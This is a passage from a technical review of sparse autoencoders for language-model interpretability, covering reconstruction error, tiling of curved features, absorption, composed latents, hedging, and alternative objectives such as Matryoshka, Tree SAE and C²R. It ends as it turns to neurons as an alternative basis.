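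To check whether a linear map can separate these sources, they built artificial activations from an SAE's own outputs, which are sparse sums by construction. They deleted latents to imitate missing features, and added noise either to the activations, to imitate a dense component, or to the reconstructions, to imitate error the SAE introduces. Their estimates of the two kinds of noise correlated at 0.98 and 0.90 with the amounts added. But the method failed on sums of random directions, so it depends on real activations resembling SAE outputs, and whether they do is part of the open question.

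If the SAE introduces the error by choosing poor strengths, a better encoder should reduce it. The researchers kept the dictionary's directions and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a search that selects latents and strengths step by step for each activation. With the same number of active latents, the total FVU fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear FVU hardly changed. This suggests that the nonlinear error comes from the directions themselves or from the limit on active latents. However, a step-by-step search may miss the best combination.

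The other attempt used SAEs from earlier in the network. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so reconstructions of the stream's earlier value and of those additions may contain information that the later SAE loses. A linear map from these reconstructions explained 4–14% of the nonlinear error and 6–10% of the total error. The later SAE's own reconstruction explained 50% of the nonlinear error, but this figure is misleading because the nonlinear error is partly calculated from that reconstruction.

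An SAE can introduce errors even when it has a latent for every feature. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses an idealised SAE that has no sparsity penalty and uses the same directions for encoding and decoding. In one example, three features have directions 120° apart in a plane and strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Equal amounts of the three directions cancel, so strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same activation. The SAE outputs 0.3, 0 and 0, which misses two of the features and leaves a quarter of the activation's squared length unexplained. A better encoder could output 0.4, 0.2 and 0 and reconstruct the activation exactly, but it still would not recover the true strengths.

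In another example, two features with strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 point in opposite directions. The SAE represents them as 0.2 and 0, which already gives a perfect reconstruction. Cui and colleagues prove that their SAE fully recovers the features only in the limit of extreme sparsity, when two features almost never occur together. This is a limit on identifying features, and it gives little direct support to a floor on reconstruction error, since an SAE can reach zero error with the wrong features.

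As a remedy, they propose giving more weight in the training loss to dimensions that seem to represent a single feature. On Pythia-160M, a small open language model, this raised automated interpretability scores by an average of 3.8 percentage points across layers.

### Covering a curve with latents

Feature manifolds offer a more specific explanation of why an SAE's directions might never be quite right. Suppose a model represents the time of day as a position on a circle of radius 1, and an SAE can use only one latent at a time to reconstruct it. With $n$ latents at equal intervals, the points with the largest error lie halfway between two neighbouring latents, at an angle of $\pi/n$ from each. The SAE's best reconstruction of such a point is the nearest point along one latent's direction, which leaves an error of length $\sin(\pi/n)$.

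| Latents on the circle | Worst squared error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 18% |
| 8 | 15% | 5% |
| 16 | 3.8% | 1.3% |
| 32 | 0.96% | 0.32% |

Keeping the worst squared error below 1% takes 32 latents, because 31 would leave 1.02%. Each latent then covers 45 minutes of the day.

Four latents pointing up, down, left and right could reconstruct every point exactly, but two of them would have to be active at most points. If each active latent adds a penalty of $\lambda$, the exact solution has a loss of $2\lambda$, while the solution with 32 latents has a loss of $\lambda$ plus an average error of about 0.003. The solution with eight times as many latents therefore has the lower loss unless $\lambda$ is below about 0.003.

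The same solution produces both splitting and leftover error. The dictionary would have 32 narrow latents for what the model represents as one continuous quantity, and every time of day between two latents would leave an error. Almost all of this error would count as nonlinear, because it reverses direction each time the point on the circle passes a latent, and no linear map can reproduce so many reversals. For 32 latents, the best linear map explains only about 0.3% of the error's variance. Splitting can also come from hierarchies of concepts, which do not require curved representations.

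A circle cannot explain an error that stays constant, however, because each doubling of the latents cuts the squared error to about a quarter. Features with more dimensions are much harder to cover. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a lower bound on the number of latents $N$ for a feature that can point in any direction within a $d$-dimensional subspace:

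$$N \geq C \left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest error allowed, relative to the feature's strength, and $k < d$ is the number of latents that may be active for the feature. The constant $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. The bound allows latents to have negative strengths, so the circle counts as 16 lines, whereas an ordinary SAE needs 32 latents for it.

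For a relative error of 0.1 and one active latent, the power in this formula is 10 in two dimensions, 100 in three and 100,000 in six. Allowing more active latents reduces it. In six dimensions, it falls to 100 with two active latents and 10 with three. With six active latents, the SAE can represent the feature exactly using six directions.

The bound for one active latent implies that the worst squared error can fall no faster than $N^{-2/(d-1)}$. In 21 dimensions, doubling the number of latents might therefore reduce the squared error by only 7%. An error falling this slowly could look almost constant over the widths that researchers have tried.

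### Whether training produces such coverings

Dalili and Mahdavi also argue that the L1 penalty pushes SAEs towards this kind of covering. Exactly reconstructing an activation of length 1 that points diagonally between two perpendicular latents requires a strength of 0.71 from each, for a total of 1.41. A new latent along the diagonal could reconstruct it with a strength of 1, so adding one lowers the penalty. They prove that such additions reduce the loss, and argue that the process continues until the latents cover the feature finely.

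Their proof depends on the feature having a fixed strength and on the SAE finding the best possible strengths for its latents. Michaud and colleagues found that SAEs tiled a thin circle but not a ring, where the feature's strength also varies. On rings and their higher-dimensional equivalents, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, one for each sign.

The encoder may explain this difference. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active whenever the activation extends far enough in one direction. On a thin circle, that rule selects an arc. On a ring, a large activation at an angle to the latent can score as high as a small one pointing along it, so no threshold selects an arc cleanly. TopK encoders select the latents with the highest scores. This selection depends much more on direction, so they might still tile a ring. Michaud and colleagues tested only ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs.

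Their main contribution is a model of how features compete for latents. Let feature $i$ be present on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens, and let $L_i(n_i)$ be the loss that remains when the SAE gives it $n_i$ latents. If each latent serves only one feature and the features occupy perpendicular subspaces, training has to solve

$$\min \sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

Each additional latent goes wherever it reduces the total loss most. Suppose frequencies follow $p_i \propto i^{-(1+s)}$, as in the earlier model of rare features, and the loss on each feature falls as $n_i^{-r}$. The number of features the SAE discovers then grows in proportion to its width $N$ when $r$ is greater than $s$, but only as $N^{(1+r)/(1+s)}$ when $r$ is smaller. With $s = 0.5$ and $r = 0.05$, for example, a dictionary ten times as wide finds only five times as many features, and the share of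 latents used for new features keeps shrinking.

Michaud and colleagues measured an $r$ of about 0.05 on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. They also made a speculative estimate of $s$, between 0.07 and 0.34, from the rate at which language models improve with size. These values would put SAEs in the bad regime. However, the researchers consider features of varying strength more realistic than hollow spheres, and regard this as the strongest argument against their own worry.

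They also looked for signs of tiling in Gemma Scope. Latents packed tightly around a curve should have neighbours pointing in almost the same direction. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, some SAEs had 10 to 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the one SAE they examined closely, all of those neighbours were dead. This is good evidence against very fine tiling, but a similarity of 0.97 corresponds to about 26 latents around a circle. Sixteen latents would have a similarity of only 0.92 to their neighbours and would not be detected. SAEs trained on Inception-v1, an image classifier, had many more near-identical latents, though these may simply be duplicates, which the L1 penalty does little to discourage.

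### Dimension and curvature in real activations

If geometry limits SAEs, extra width should help least in the layers with the most complicated geometry. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski et al., 2026) tests this on 844 Gemma Scope SAEs from all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It estimates the intrinsic dimension of each layer's activations (the number of independent ways in which nearby activations differ) and their curvature (how quickly the set of activations bends away from a flat approximation).

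Error fell more slowly with width in the more curved layers. Curvature alone accounted for 98% of the variation between layers in Gemma 2 2B and 93% in 9B. Geometry and SAE performance both change with depth, so the researchers tested whether depth could explain the relationship. They predicted results for blocks of layers after leaving those layers and their immediate neighbours out of the fit. Intrinsic dimension and curvature together explained 83% of the variance in the 2B model and 96% in the 9B model. The best depth-based formula explained 18% in the 9B model and did worse than guessing the average in the 2B model.

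There is less evidence about a floor. Only six layers, three in each model, had SAEs of enough different widths to fit a constant term. In both models, the layers with higher dimension and curvature had higher floors. Two sets of three layers would both fall into the predicted order by chance about once in 36 tries.

Dimension and curvature rise together in real models, so Zaher and colleagues also trained TopK SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces in which they varied the two independently. Among curved surfaces with at least seven dimensions, dimension explained 82% of the variation in how fast error fell as the SAEs got wider, and curvature explained 9%. At the largest width, 4,096 latents, curvature explained 51% of the variation in the remaining error, and dimension explained 23%. The SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly. Curvature alone can therefore leave some error, at least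 in dictionaries of this size.

The number of directions needed to describe a curved surface helps explain why. Close to any point, a $d$-dimensional surface looks flat, and $d$ directions can describe it. Describing how it bends can take up to $d(d+1)/2$ more. A seven-dimensional surface may therefore need $7 + 28 = 35$ directions, slightly more than the 32 latents that these SAEs could use at once. At the six Gemma layers, the estimated dimension ranged from about 15 to 26. By the same count, that gives at least 135 directions, well above the L0 of 50 at which the researchers compared floors.

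In an appendix, Zaher and colleagues argue that this mismatch would leave an error even with infinitely many latents, though their main text leaves the infinite limit open. The appendix's claim is doubtful because, as latents become denser, each one covers a smaller patch of the surface, and the bend within the patch shrinks towards zero. Gao and colleagues' remark that an infinitely wide dictionary could give every activation its own latent leads to the same conclusion.

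### Latents with more than one direction

If the problem is that each latent has only one direction, a natural solution is to give it several. Dalili and Mahdavi propose subspace-aware sparse autoencoders (SASA), which arrange directions into small groups. The encoder keeps the few groups with the strongest overall response. Sparsity is counted by group, so all the directions in a chosen group can be active. A penalty discourages groups from using more dimensions than they need. For a single feature of fixed strength, they prove that the best solution places the whole feature in one group if the group is large enough.

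SASA's results on real models are better for feature splitting than for unexplained variance. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, earlier SAEs had used 35 latents for days, months and years, while a single SASA group of six directions responded to all of these and to seasons. In a comparison of six designs with the same training data, SASA had the lowest absorption score, 0.046, compared with 0.114 for TopK. But it explained the least variance, 98.9%, while the others explained at least 99.3%. On the larger Mistral-7B, SASA explained 98.6% of the variance and an existing SAE explained 96.7%, but other researchers had trained that SAE, so the designs may not account for the whole difference.

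Groups also take more work to interpret, because a group identifies a subspace but not what the positions within it mean. Dalili and Mahdavi still relied on manual inspection to find out. The group for time also missed some of the variance, since its six directions cannot span the 14 dimensions that hold 90% of the variance among these concepts in GPT-2's raw activations.

Engels and colleagues instead suggest adding a small dense channel alongside the sparse dictionary. This channel could carry any linear error that lies in a few dimensions and is present on most tokens. It probably would not help with errors that the SAE introduces.

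### From "constant so far" to "irreducible"

The claim that adding latents will never remove the nonlinear error rests mainly on results from two layers of the Gemma 2 models. The Gemma Scope SAEs for those layers come in seven widths, from about 16,000 to about 1 million latents, a 64-fold range. If the nonlinear error fell as $n^{-0.05}$, where $n$ is the number of latents, it would drop by 19% over that range. Small differences in L0 between the SAEs might hide such a trend. In the four other layers that Engels and colleagues examined for this, the nonlinear error fell as the number of latents grew.

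The widest SAEs may also have had too little training. Google trained the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 latents on 4 billion tokens and those with 1 million latents on 16 billion tokens. Zaher and colleagues calculate that the largest SAEs needed about 60 billion tokens to be equally well trained, if Gao and colleagues' estimate for GPT-4 also applies to these SAEs. Latents that have not finished converging have less accurate directions, which should add to the nonlinear error. With longer training, the nonlinear error might fall as SAEs get wider instead of staying constant.

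The flat lines also come from only one type of encoder, JumpReLU. Llama Scope uses TopK, but it has only two widths per layer, so Engels and colleagues did not use it to study the effect of width. Gradient pursuit changed the encoder only after training, when the directions had already adapted to JumpReLU.

This part of the error is probably not literally "irreducible", because a dictionary of unlimited width could cover any curved surface as finely as needed. The claim is defensible for widths that someone could train. Based on the exponent in Dalili and Mahdavi's bound, covering a 20-dimensional feature to a relative error of 0.1 would take on the order of $10^{19}$ latents if only one were active at a time. With five active for that feature, it would take about 1,000, but those five count toward the small L0 shared by all the features in the activation.

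## The view that splitting comes from the training objective

An SAE can misdescribe an activation even when the activation contains few features, each feature has a single direction, and the reconstruction is perfect. Training favors descriptions that use few latents, and the one that uses the fewest does not always list the features the activation contains. On this view, the loss function produces many of the narrow latents in a wide dictionary and many of the gaps in its general latents, so both are weak evidence about the subject model.

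### Why a sparsity penalty rewards absorption

Suppose the subject model represents two features, "starts with S" and "is the word *short*", as perpendicular directions $s$ and $w$ of length 1, and each feature has a strength of 1 when present. The activation for "sun" is then $s$, and the activation for "short" is $s + w$. A dictionary with one latent for each feature reconstructs both activations exactly. On "short", both latents are active at strength 1, so the L0 and the L1 norm are each 2.

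If the "short" latent instead points along the diagonal, $(s + w)/\sqrt{2}$, it can reconstruct "short" by itself with a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, for an L0 of 1 and an L1 norm of about 1.41. This requires the "starts with S" latent to be inactive on "short", which is easy to achieve with the encoder. If that latent's row of the encoder matrix is $s - w$, its score is 1 on "sun" and $1 - 1 = 0$ on "short". The reconstruction is as good as before, but the "starts with S" latent now responds to words that start with S, except "short".

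This works because one feature implies the other. Every occurrence of "short" starts with S, so the merged latent never adds $s$ where it does not belong.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named the effect in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and reproduced it with artificial activations. The activations combined four perpendicular features, one present 25% of the time and the others 5% each, and the SAE had four latents. When the features occurred independently, each got its own latent. When one of the rarer features could occur only alongside the common one, absorption occurred. At these frequencies, absorption lowers the average number of active latents for the pair from 0.30 to 0.25. The SAE had no spare latents, so absorption does not require an overly wide dictionary.

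Less regular data produced partial absorption. When the rarer feature occurred with the common one only 95% of the time, the common feature's latent stayed active when both were present, but at a strength of 0.67. When the common feature varied in strength, its latent's activation dropped to 0.22 on typical joint occurrences and to zero on weak ones.

Chanin and colleagues also prove that absorption lowers the loss. They describe a path from separate latents ($\delta = 0$) to full absorption ($\delta = 1$) along which the reconstruction stays perfect. If both features are present with probability $p_{11}$ and only the general one with probability $p_{10}$, the average L1 penalty is

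$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

which falls steadily as $\delta$ grows. The proof assumes perpendicular features of fixed strength, perfect implication and no offsets. It also lets the absorbing latent's direction grow longer, which exaggerates the saving, since the penalty on "short" then falls to 1 instead of 1.41. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, keep the length at 1 and still find that absorption always lowers the L1 penalty. They make the same argument for TopK, where absorption frees one of the $k$ places for another feature. Neither proof shows that the best possible dictionary absorbs, only that a dictionary with separate latents can lower its loss by moving in that direction.

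### The first-letter test

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in language models using first letters, because they could check the first letter of any token. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and recorded the residual stream at that word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled activations, and compared it with the SAE latent closest to it in direction.

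None of the Gemma Scope SAEs matched the probes. At low L0, the latents were rarely active on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones, and at high L0 the reverse was true.

One latent in layer 3 looked like a good detector of words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses into a number between 0 and 1, was 0.81. But it was inactive on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. The "short" latent was only about a fifth as similar to the S probe as the main latent was, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed roughly the same amount of the S direction.

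Setting the "short" latent to zero lowered the model's score for the letter S by more than 6 logits relative to the other letters, while no other latent changed it by as much as 0.5. Setting the "short" latent to zero had no significant effect after the researchers removed the S direction from it. The model was therefore using the S component of the "short" latent to spell the word.

The researchers measure how often this happens. They begin with the latent that best detects a letter and add more latents as long as each raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. This keeps harmless splitting, such as one dictionary's separate latents for "L" and "l", from counting as absorption. They then collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but that activate none of these latents. A word counts as absorbed if one other latent clearly has the largest effect on the spelling and points at least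 slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and a few L1 and TopK SAEs they trained on two other small models. Average absorption rates reached about 0.35 and were higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. If the loss function causes absorption, more training data should not reduce it. This fits Ghosh and colleagues' finding that absorption did not steadily decline with more data.

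The measure probably undercounts absorption, because it ignores partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb a feature together. On the other hand, Shi and colleagues point out that the researchers chose its thresholds by hand and gave no estimate of false positives. The measure also stops working at about layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, where the model has already moved information about the letter to a later token. First letters may also be unusually prone to absorption. Every word implies its first letter, so any latent for a single word could absorb it, and few other concepts have so many latents that could absorb them.

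### Latents that combine independent features

Absorption requires one feature to imply another, at least most of the time, but sparsity can also favour merging unrelated features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can describe any coloured shape using two of them, such as "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine latents can give each combination its own latent and use only one at a time. With ten colours and ten shapes, the two dictionaries would need 20 and 100 latents. Only a wide dictionary has room for all the combinations, and the sparsity penalty is lower when it includes them.

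Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, looked for such combinations by moving latents between dictionaries of different sizes, a method they call stitching. They used eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two from Gemma Scope. If adding a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one reduces the reconstruction error, that latent carries information the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already covered the same information, and the reconstruction includes it twice.

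Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers sorted latents by their cosine similarity to the nearest direction in the smaller dictionary. For GPT-2, latents with a similarity below 0.7 usually reduced the error, and the researchers called these novel. According to Shi and colleagues, adding all the novel latents cut the squared error by about 10%. This supports the defenders of larger dictionaries, since it shows that small ones leave out some features.

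The remaining latents mostly covered information that the smaller dictionary already had. Leask and colleagues swapped groups of them into the smaller dictionary in place of the corresponding latents. On average, each swap lowered both the error and the L0. Some of the replacements were ordinary splits. Others closely matched several latents of the smaller dictionary, as a "blue square" latent would match both "blue" and "square".

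The researchers then tried to break latents down by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each of the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary, explaining 55% of their variance. It broke down a latent for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "prominent figures", among others. Its latents also resembled those of smaller ordinary SAEs, which suggests that many latents in the wide dictionary were combinations of the same parts.

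The meta-SAE leaves 45% of the variance unexplained, and part of that could be whatever is specific to Einstein. Shi and colleagues also note that the meta-SAE analyses only the SAE's weights, and that no one intervened on the subject model to check whether that model uses the parts separately. The division between novel and overlapping latents is rough, since the similarities vary continuously and 0.7 is a convenient cutoff.

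Bricken and colleagues' main evidence that split latents reflect real distinctions was that the latents affect predictions in different and sensible ways. Composed latents still weaken this evidence, because a latent that merely added a general "the" direction to an "abstract algebra" direction would also favour words like "quotient".

Leask and colleagues also trained two dictionaries of 3,072 latents from different random starting points. In one dictionary, 94% of the latents had a counterpart in the other with a similarity of at least 0.7. This agreement doesn't establish that there is a single true set of features, because both dictionaries had the same width and loss function and so would share any distortions that these cause.

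A dictionary with more latents can have a lower loss even when the data contain no finer structure. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which the data were two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary with two latents, for sparsity weights up to about 7.

### Narrow dictionaries and a low L0

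Narrowing the dictionary does not solve the problem, because it introduces the opposite fault, called hedging. A dictionary with fewer latents than there are features can lower its reconstruction error by mixing correlated features into one latent, and this gets worse as the dictionary narrows. Weakening the sparsity penalty, which causes absorption, does not remove hedging, because hedging comes from the reconstruction term.

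Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, show that a similar mixing occurs when a dictionary is wide enough but its L0 is too low. They used BatchTopK SAEs, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of tokens instead of the number on each token. Their artificial data had five features, each present 40% of the time, so two were present on average. One feature tended to occur together with each of the other four. They started an SAE at the correct solution but limited its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each took on a small amount of the first.

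When an SAE has too few active latents to represent every feature, it has to leave some out. It can reduce its average error by adding to a latent a small amount of another feature that is probably present. If two features rarely occur together, the latent for one includes a negative amount of the other instead. The researchers suggest that a latent for French poetry might contain some negative "Harry Potter" for this reason.

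They repeated the test with 50 features, of which 11 were present on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct directions. They also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error. Researchers commonly judge SAE designs by their error at a given L0, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues did for JumpReLU. In this experiment, researchers using that comparison would have rejected the correct dictionary.

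An L0 that is too high also mixes features, but it does less harm because many latents remain correct. An SAE recovers the features when its L0 starts high and gradually decreases to the right value, but it does not fully recover them when its L0 starts too low.

The right L0 for a language model is harder to find. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expected mixing to make latents more similar, so they measured the average similarity between pairs of decoder directions. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this similarity rose sharply once L0 dropped below about 200. Small groups of latents were also most useful for classifying text at around that L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

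However, there may be no single best L0. At an L0 of 750, some latents in Gemma seemed to be active too often and others too rarely. Setting L0 to 200 should reduce both mixing and absorption, but a person would then have to read 200 latents for every token.

### Which latents can coexist

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, explains splitting and absorption as two ways of satisfying the same mathematical condition. The theory assumes an idealised SAE with an L1 penalty, directions of length 1, and the best possible latent strengths for every activation. Dorrell asks which sets of latents training could converge to, without assuming anything about the true features.

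For two latents $a$ and $b$ whose directions have an angle $\theta$ between them, the condition can be written as

$$\min_{a=0} \frac{b - \bar{b}}{\bar{b}} \;\leq\; -\cos\theta \;\leq\; \max_{a=0} \frac{b - \bar{b}}{\bar{b}}$$

Here $b$ is the second latent's strength on a token, $\bar{b}$ is its average over all tokens, and the minimum and maximum cover only the tokens on which $a$ is inactive. If the condition fails, a small change to the latents will lower the loss.

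Let $a$ be a latent for dogs and $b$ a latent for labradors that is active only when $a$ is. The minimum and the maximum are then both −1, which forces $\cos\theta = 1$, so the two latents would have to point in the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain both as distinct latents.

Latents that are never active together can easily pass. If two of them are perpendicular, $-\cos\theta$ is 0, and the range includes 0 as long as $b$ is sometimes above its average while $a$ is inactive. Splitting produces such latents by replacing "dog" with one latent for each breed. Absorption produces them by keeping a "labrador" latent and turning "dog" into "dog of any other breed".

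The theory also predicts a form of hedging. If a dictionary has a "dog" latent but no "labrador" latent, the optimal "dog" direction must include some of the labrador direction, however different the two directions are. A missing feature can stay entirely in the error vector only if it varies enough while each latent is inactive.

Dorrell checked an L1 SAE trained on GPT-2 Small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents, but violations appeared when the same SAE was run on code or on French and German text. For example, a latent for French loan words, which is rarely active on English text, was active throughout French text and so became a parent of a latent for words like "as". The SAE's latents lacked such hierarchies only on the kind of text it was trained on. The absence of parent and child latents in an ordinary dictionary is therefore no evidence that the subject model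 lacks hierarchies.

Adding latents does not solve the problem. As in Dalili and Mahdavi's argument about the L1 penalty, a new latent that points straight at an activation can replace two active ones and lower the penalty. With unlimited width, the optimal dictionary has a separate latent for every direction in which data lie, measured from the SAE's offset. For a feature that varies along a curve, this is the tiling that Michaud and colleagues describe. Splitting in L1 SAEs would therefore end only when every distinct direction in the data had its own latent, not at the idealised set of features that Bricken and colleagues conjectured.

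The condition is necessary but not sufficient for latents to be optimal. The theory also leaves out the limits of real encoders, and it does not directly cover TopK or JumpReLU.

### Changing the objective

If the loss function causes the problem, a different loss function should reduce it. Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues proposed in 2025, divide the dictionary into nested groups and require each group to reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it. In one dictionary of 65,536 latents, the first 2,048 form the smallest group, and the next group contains these and 6,144 more. Suppose that "starts with S" is in the smallest group and "short" is not. The "starts with S" latent then has to be active on "short", because the smallest group has no other way to reconstruct that part of the activation.

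*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the encoder. Latents in the upper levels of the tree are parents of those lower down, and a child can be active only when its parent is. The loss also measures how well each level, combined with the levels above it, reconstructs the activation. During training, the method periodically moves inactive children to parents that are often active or have large errors.

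Jin and colleagues leave the architecture alone and add a penalty, which they call cross-sample consistency regularisation or C²R. For each latent $i$, they find the latent $j$ with the most similar direction and add

$$\rho_{ij}^2\left(\|Z_i\|_2 + \|Z_j\|_2\right)$$

Here $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the two directions, and $\|Z_i\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of latent $i$'s squared strengths over a batch of tokens.

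In a batch with 5 occurrences of "short" and 20 other words that start with S, separate latents have a total L1 norm of $25 + 5 = 30$. Absorption lowers it to $20 + 5\sqrt{2} \approx 27.1$, so an L1 penalty favours absorption. The sum in C²R's brackets is $\sqrt{25} + \sqrt{5} \approx 7.2$ for separate latents and $\sqrt{20} + \sqrt{10} \approx 7.6$ after absorption, so it favours separate latents. In this example, that is true as long as "short" makes up less than half of the S words. The factor $\rho_{ij}^2$ also favours separate latents, since it is 0 for perpendicular latents and 0.5 after absorption. A similar condition held for 88% of the 4,555 absorption pairs that the researchers checked.

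They compared C²R with three other designs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They trained each design five times, with dictionaries of 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100. OrtSAE, one of the three, penalises similarity between directions regardless of how often the latents are active. C²R, Matryoshka and OrtSAE were all built on BatchTopK.

| Design | Absorption rate | Latents per first letter | KL score |
|---|---|---|---|
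| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 1.10 | 0.9621 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 1.07 | 0.9597 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 1.06 | 0.9615 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 1.04 | 0.9628 |

The KL score measures how closely the subject model's predictions match its original predictions when reconstructions replace its activations. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is as bad as zeroing the activations.

Matryoshka reduced absorption the most, by about 80%. C²R came second in Jin and colleagues' own figures, with a reduction of about two-thirds, although they describe it as the best on absorption in these runs. Its lead over OrtSAE is smaller than the variation between runs. Matryoshka's reconstruction score falls short of perfect by about 6% more than BatchTopK's, though the difference looks tiny on this scale. C²R's reconstruction was no worse than BatchTopK's at the strength the researchers chose, but it began to suffer when they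 doubled that strength. The number of latents per letter barely differs between the designs, because one latent was nearly always enough even for BatchTopK.

Tree SAEs also seem to avoid the loss in reconstruction quality. Cao and colleagues trained SAEs with about 24,000 latents on layer 5 of GPT-2 Small. Their design did about as well as Matryoshka on absorption and splitting, and it reconstructed activations better than Matryoshka or TopK. However, it had many dead latents, because a child latent whose parent is rarely active gets little training. Another design, based on matching pursuit, had the best reconstruction in the comparison but more absorption than TopK, so low reconstruction error is not a sign that a dictionary has avoided absorption.

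A dictionary with a hierarchy can also contain false parents. One of Cao and colleagues' latents responded mainly to words about time, such as "today" and "morning". A latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" passed the usual test for being the time latent's child because that latent was always weakly active on those words. The researchers therefore also require both latents to point towards the child's concept, but some pairs in their trees still fail this requirement.

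All of these methods assume something about the structure of features. Matryoshka and Tree SAEs assume a hierarchy, but this does not show that the subject model uses one, as Shi and colleagues say of Matryoshka. C²R discourages latents with similar directions, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that it may suppress features that really are similar. Matryoshka's smallest group is a narrow dictionary, so it should be prone to hedging. Almost all the evidence on absorption comes from first-letter tasks, so a method could do well because it suits those tasks in particular.

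### Whether the subject model merges the features itself

Researchers can call an absorbing or composed latent a mistake only if they know which features the subject model has. They know this for artificial data, where the SAE merged features that were separate by construction. For a language model, they rely on a list of concepts that seem natural to people. Shi and colleagues raise the possibility that the model itself merges correlated features. If it does, a dictionary with merged latents would describe the model correctly, and the researchers' list would be wrong.

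Activations alone often cannot show whether a model has two separate features, $s$ and $w$, or a single feature with the direction $s + w$ for the word "short". Since "short" always starts with S, $w$ never appears without $s$, and the two cases look identical on this word. A model might also gain nothing from representing them separately if later layers never use one without the other.

Interventions can give a clearer answer. In the case of "short", removing only the S direction from the absorbing latent eliminated the latent's effect on spelling. Later layers evidently got the letter from the same direction that the probe had found across S words in general. The model therefore uses the property "starts with S" on "short" too, and the general latent's failure to activate there is an error of the SAE. However, this evidence covers only one latent in one dictionary.

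Researchers have not run an equivalent test on composed latents. For "Einstein", they could remove the "Germany" component and check whether the model predicts German places less often while its other predictions still fit a scientist. If so, the model uses the parts separately, and the single latent hides that structure. If removing one part disrupts all of the model's predictions about Einstein, the latent in the wide dictionary is probably a real unit. The answer could also vary between latents, since a model may have a separate feature for a very famous physicist but represent most physicists as combinations of more general features.

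## The view that other tools should replace the dictionary

Whether "Einstein" is one unit or several depends on the SAE as well as the subject model, and some researchers would rather avoid the question. An SAE leaves error vectors because it only approximates the subject model's activations, and latents split because researchers train wider dictionaries. If most dark matter and splitting come from the SAE in this way, researchers can avoid both by studying the subject model's own parts or by describing its activations in another form.

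Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue for using neurons instead in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They list error terms, splitting and absorption among the faults of learned dictionaries, and add that using dictionaries to follow a model through its training takes extra computation. Neurons are already part of the model, so they need no separate training.

### What a neuron computes and writes

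Besides attention, each layer of a transformer has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The neurons are the MLP's hidden units. In Llama, Qwen and many other current models, neuron $j$ reads the residual stream $x$ (after a rescaling) and computes an activation $h_j$, and the MLP adds up what all its neurons write:

$$h_j = \text{SiLU}(g_j \cdot x)\,(u_j \cdot x), \qquad \text{MLP output} = \sum_j h_j\, w_j$$

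The vectors $g_j$, $u_j$ and $w_j$ are fixed once training ends. The function $\text{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$ is close to $z$ for large positive scores and close to zero for very negative ones, so the first factor works as a gate. With a gate score of 3 and a second score of 2, the activation is about 5.7, and the neuron adds $5.7\,w_j$ to the residual stream. If the second score is −2, it adds $-5.7\,w_j$. If the gate score is −3 and the second score is 2, the activation is about −0.3. Because a neuron can add a positive or negative multiple of $w_j$, some researchers interpret the two signs, or poles, separately.

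The sum has the same form as an SAE's reconstruction, but it is exact, so there is no error vector. The architecture also fixes the number of neurons, so nobody has to choose a width. But almost every neuron has a nonzero activation on every token, and Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers. Neurons can replace latents only if most of these activations are negligible and people can describe the rest. Even then, they would account only for what the MLPs write to the residual stream, which also contains the output of attention.

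### How many neurons matter

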